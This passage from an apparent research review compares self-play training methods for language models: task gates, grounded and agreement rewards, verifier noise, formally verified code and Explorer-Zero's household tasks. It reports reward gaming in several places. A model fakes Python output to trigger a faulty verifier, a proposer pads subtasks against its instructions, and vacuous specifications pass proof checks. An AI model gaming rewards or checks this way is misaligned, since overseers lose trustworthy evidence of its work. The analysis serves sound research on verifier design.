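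Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kinds of theorem that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training it to favour theorems that the solver proved shortly before it solved the target. Lean would check the proofs, so the Guide couldn't earn reward by declaring a target solved. But a Guide trained this way could earn high reward by picking out targets that the solver was about to prove anyway. In their main run, the solver trained on more of the proposer's theorems for a target as it came closer to solving that target. The theorems may have helped, or the solver may have been getting better at that kind of mathematics and become able to prove both.

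## Does filtering the tasks work better than improving the reward?

Bailey and colleagues discouraged useless theorems by lowering the proposer's reward for them. A designer can also leave the reward alone and keep bad tasks out of training. Pu and colleagues tested both approaches in one self-play system and concluded that filtering the tasks matters more than changing the reward.

### A gate and two rewards

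Their system resembles Absolute Zero's deduction task, with one model writing Python programs and predicting their outputs. A data gate controls which tasks enter the solver's training pool. In its strict setting, the gate works like Absolute Zero's determinism check, admitting only programs that run and give the same output twice. With the gate off, the system admits any proposal it can parse, including programs that crash.

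Each role's reward either uses Python's output or does without it:

| Role | Grounded reward | Ungrounded reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solver | 1 if the answer matches Python's output | the share of 16 attempts that give the same answer |
| Proposer | 1 minus the solve rate, judged by Python's output | 1 minus the solve rate, judged by the output the proposer itself claimed |

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations. Before training, the model predicted 14% of outputs correctly on a separate test. With the gate on, all three runs reached an accuracy of 67% to 71%. The fully grounded run did best, but the run in which neither reward used Python's output still reached 67%. With the gate off, all four runs ended below 1%, including the fully grounded one. They also got worse at finding inputs and at writing code.

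The gated run with ungrounded rewards still had outside help, because it used Python to filter the tasks. The gate ensured that nearly every task had an answer, although it didn't give the solver that answer.

The evidence that the gate prevents collapse permanently is weaker. The study used a single model with 4 billion parameters and trained it for at most 700 steps. At 8 tasks per step, the solver saw no more than 5,600 tasks, fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when its accuracy peaked. A longer run might have collapsed despite the gate. Still, the gate made a large difference within those 700 steps, since the ungated solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed within about 200.

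### Two routes to collapse

Without a gate, a solver rewarded for agreement learns to agree with itself on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues track this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In both ungated runs with this reward, the difference rose to about 1, so the attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad tasks received higher rewards than good ones, so the reward did not limit their influence on training.

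The grounded solvers failed for another reason. The pool filled up with programs whose output is ambiguous, such as this one:

```python
def f(words):
    return list(set(words))
```

The function removes duplicates from a list of words. Python can return the remaining words in a different order each time it starts, so the stored "right" answer is the order that came up when the system ran the program. Even a solver that traces the program without error has to guess the order. The outputs of some other programs depended on side effects or on how Python displays decimals.

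This explains why a grounded solver would stop improving. It doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell to 0.002, far below the untrained model's 0.14, because an uninformative reward shouldn't consistently favour wrong answers.

### Can a truthful proposer make things worse?

Two of the ungated runs rewarded the solver for agreement and differed only in the proposer's reward. The run that judged the proposer by Python's output collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, and they think access to the truth leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge fastest. This seems to conflict with their other claim, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks.

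The reward formulas suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose a program returns 4 and the solver answers 5 every time. The solver gets full reward for agreeing with itself, and the grounded proposer gets 1 − 0 = 1 because no attempt was right. If the solver answered 4 every time, the proposer would get nothing. The grounded proposer therefore does best by finding tasks on which the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, and training on those tasks makes the solver more confident in its errors. An ungrounded proposer finds such tasks less reliably because it compares the solver's answers with its own guess.

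The evidence for the paradox is weak in either case, because it rests on the speed of two runs that both ended near zero. When the researchers repeated the comparison in an artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy.

### An environment without ambiguity

The artificial language has 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, `MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y))` gives 10 when x is 2 and y is 5. Every valid expression has exactly one integer as its output, and the model can't have met the language before. The untrained model scored about 0.53. After training, the scores were:

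| Gate | Solver's reward | Grounded proposer | Ungrounded proposer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | grounded | 0.61 | not run |
| on | agreement | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| off | grounded | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| off | agreement | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The gains with the gate on are modest relative to that error, but the drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be sampling noise.

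Without a gate, the grounded solvers did not collapse, although they didn't clearly improve either. This narrows the main claim that no reward is sufficient once the gate is gone. The claim holds for Python, where a program can have several outputs. Where ambiguity can't arise, an accurate reward was enough to keep the solver stable. Pu and colleagues reasonably reply that the language itself acts as a gate, but this also means that the experiments don't really compare filtering with grounding. The strict gate is grounded too, because it works by running the program, so the designer's choice is partly about where in the loop to use the interpreter.

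### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues then changed the gate so that it admitted each invalid task with probability ε. They used ungrounded rewards for both roles and tried seven values of ε from 0 to 1.

The problem showed up in the training data before test accuracy fell much. At a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

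The damage was harder to detect on a second test, which mixed output prediction with other, often easier, problems. At a leak of 40%, the model scored 0.329 on this test, slightly above the untrained model's 0.313, and the score fell below that starting level only at 70%. The damage at 40% was clear only in comparison with the strictly gated run, which scored 0.619.

The leak rate can understate how contaminated the pool is. If a share *b* of all proposals is invalid, the invalid share of what gets in is

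εb / (1 − b + εb)

Suppose a filter admits every valid proposal and 5% of invalid ones. The resulting pool is about 5% invalid if half of the proposals are invalid, but 31% invalid if nine in ten are. A proposer that drifts towards broken programs can therefore fill the pool with them even if the filter doesn't change.

The researchers also trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. They conclude that relaxing the gate is harmful even after the model has stabilised. But a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm, and it is hard to see why a later leak would be worse. The runs may vary a lot by chance.

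### Why fixed tasks seem more forgiving

These results look surprising beside research on models that train on a fixed set of problems. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier's quality as

J = P(accepts | right answer) − P(accepts | wrong answer)

A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. If *p* is the chance that the model answers wrongly, their approximation of GRPO training gives

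rate of change of *p* = −η · J · *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out whenever J is above 0 and take over whenever it is below. In theory, moderate noise only slows learning down. Their experiments on Python problems showed the predicted switch at J = 0.

A gate that admits every valid task and a share ε of the invalid ones has J = 1 − ε, which is 0.6 at a leak of 40%. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play tolerates much less noise than the theory allows, because bad tasks lead the proposer to write more of them. This feedback is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The theory concerns how well the *reward* identifies right answers, and the leak experiment rewarded the solver for agreement. That reward can favour a popular wrong answer over the right one, so the reward's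 J can be negative for a task however good the gate is. A leak experiment with a grounded solver would have been a better test.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide the most encouraging evidence about noise. They trained models on 374 Python problems and randomly reversed some test results. With up to 15% noise, the best score stayed within 2 points of the score from clean training. In a revised version, they report a loss of less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20%, and about 2 points at 30%, but say that this does not establish a safe threshold. They redrew the noise each time, so a problem that got a wrong verdict once would probably get a right one later. They did not test a verifier that keeps making the same mistake.

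Replacing the tests with a language model as judge hurt training more. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the solver's best score was 0.871, compared with about 0.90 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the solver's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, even as the judge's marks went up.

Persistent errors also did more harm in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Earlier work had reported that models learn well even from wholly incorrect answer keys, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the "incorrect" answers in one such dataset were right. After they removed these, models trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than models trained on correct answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the score fell by 1.5%. They also corrected a set of 600 database-query problems, 62% of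 which contained human errors. Training on the uncorrected versions gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

The most important factor may be whether the model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals using a verifier with deliberate errors. Random errors slowed learning but left the final accuracy about the same. When the verifier instead accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives the resulting accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a verifier without errors. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The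 initial error rate did not predict final accuracy well, because the model could raise that rate by learning the trigger.

Persistent errors aren't always this damaging. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a test suite that people use, where the mistakes recur on the same tasks. In an experiment included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, leaks in unit tests raised training reward by more than 8 points but didn't affect accuracy on other problems.

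Self-play gives a system another way to exploit a verifier's errors. On fixed problems, the solver can exploit only the errors those problems contain. In self-play, a proposer can write new problems that contain more errors, and it will tend to do so if those errors earn it reward. A tolerance measured on fixed problems is therefore likely to be too high for self-play, but the leak experiment doesn't show by how much.

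### The strict gate runs out of tasks

The strict gate kept training stable, but the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in the run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. The proposer writes 128 programs per step, so the pool gained about one new task per step, while the solver trains on eight. The solver learned quickly for 160 steps while new problems were arriving, then more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old ones, and then stalled.

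A leak of up to 20% didn't increase the share of proposals admitted, so the gate's strictness doesn't seem to be the problem. Pu and colleagues blame the proposer, which stopped producing new tasks of a suitable difficulty. They recommend keeping the gate strict and occasionally adding tasks from outside. That would probably help, but people would have to do some of the work that self-play was supposed to save them.

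### Proofs instead of test runs

Running a program twice shows that it is probably deterministic, but not that it works on every possible input. *Propose, Solve, Verify*, which trains a model to write formally verified Rust code, uses a stricter check.

The proposer writes a specification, which defines what inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function along with a proof that it meets the specification, and software called Verus checks the proof. If Verus accepts the proof, the function meets the specification for every permitted input.

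Each round works as follows:

1. The solver makes 10 attempts at each specification.
2. Verus checks the attempts, and the solver trains on at most one verified solution per specification.
3. The system labels each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible, depending on how many attempts succeeded.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled examples and writes new specifications at a requested difficulty.

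Verus sometimes rejects a correct function because it can't verify the proof. The researchers train only on successes so that the solver isn't penalised for correct work. The proposer adapts through the examples it sees rather than through training, so no reward encourages it to write lenient specifications.

The solver was a 3-billion-parameter model. The process started from 274 specifications translated from existing ones, and the table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt:

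| | Starting specifications | MBPP | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new problems | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Full system | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Training on unverified solutions too | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples every round | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

MBPP and HumanEval are programming problem sets that the model didn't train on. Without verified solutions, the self-made problems brought no clear benefit on any of the three sets.

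This system also filters its tasks, using Verus to check whether each specification is well formed. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. But removing the filter didn't affect the solver's performance, because the solver can't produce a verified solution to a malformed specification, and tasks without one never enter training. The filter's only benefit was saving compute, since the solver had to make about twice as many attempts without it. Here the check on solutions mattered more than the filter on tasks, the opposite of what Pu and colleagues found in Python.

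### Reaching the goal before setting it

Many tasks have no formal specification. To check whether an assistant has made the right playlist, someone normally has to write a test for that request. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer carry out the task first, as Alice did for Bob.

The proposer explores an environment, announces a task and then does it. In one example from a simulated household, it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and put it back. The system saved the household's state when the proposer declared the subtask of cooling the plate, and again when it finished the task. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the written task. It gets a reward of 1 if its final state matches the saved one. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks whose saved states it reached.

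A simple filter rejects tasks that lack a final description, repeat a subtask, or mention an object or app that the proposer never encountered. The proposer can't set an impossible task unless its description is misleading, and it doesn't write the code that checks for success.

Liu and colleagues compared this with two earlier kinds of check. One adapts R-Zero, taking the most common final state among the solver's attempts as the right one. The other is Zhou and colleagues' method, in which the model writes its own tests. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the benchmarks' own tasks:

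| | Household | Science experiments | Phone-style apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Majority vote | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-written tests | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Training on human-made tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |

The first two columns are for a 4-billion-parameter model and the last is for one with 30 billion.

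Partial credit seems to have contributed more than the saved states to the improvement over self-written tests. Without subtasks, Explorer-Zero scored 24.7% on the science experiments and 45.8% on the apps, which is worse than with self-written tests. Partial credit helps most on hard tasks. If the solver has a 1% chance of success, all 16 attempts will fail about 85% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives it nothing to learn from.

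The proposer's reward for a valid task leaves some room for gaming. If *p* is the solve rate, it earns

1 − |2*p* − 1| + 0.3 × (number of subtasks) + 0.3 × (kinds of action used)

A task that the solver completes half the time, with no subtasks and two kinds of action, earns 1.6. A task that it always completes, with three subtasks and three kinds of action, earns 1.8. So the proposer can make up for a task that is far too easy by declaring more subtasks. In one published example, the proposer counted logging in to a music app as a subtask, although its instructions prohibited this, and the gate didn't catch it. The subtasks also became more connected during training, with later steps more often using results from earlier ones, so this kind of padding wasn't the only change.

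### Is the specification worth meeting?

A proof checker can be perfectly reliable and still approve worthless work. Consider this specification for Verus:

```rust
fn f(x: i32) -> (y: i32)
    requires x > 5, x < 3,
    ensures y == 1000,
```

The specification requires a function to return 1000 whenever *x* is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the verifier would accept nearly any function, including one that returns 7. This makes the specification the formal counterpart of `return 1`. The specification check in *Propose, Solve, Verify* would let it through because it tests only whether a specification is well formed. The untrained proposer has no incentive to write specifications like this, but a proposer rewarded for its solver's successes would.

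Rejecting tasks that the solver always completes would catch this example, but not a specification that is merely incomplete. If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Likewise, a proof that the tidying robot's program always leaves the floor clear would be valid even if the program piles the toys on the sofa.

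People make these mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks for formal proofs. Some theorems were trivially true as stated, and others were impossible to prove. Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Models that translate ordinary questions into formal ones can also get the translation wrong. In one such system that the survey covers, about 15% of the accepted answers were incorrect.

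A specification can match its author's intent exactly and still describe something nobody should want. If Explorer-Zero's proposer flooded a simulated bathroom and described the task accurately, the system would save the flooded state as the goal and give the solver full reward for reproducing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks measure whether the solver completed a task, "not whether a task is safe or appropriate". Outside benchmarks, they recommend limiting what the agent may do and having people oversee consequential actions.
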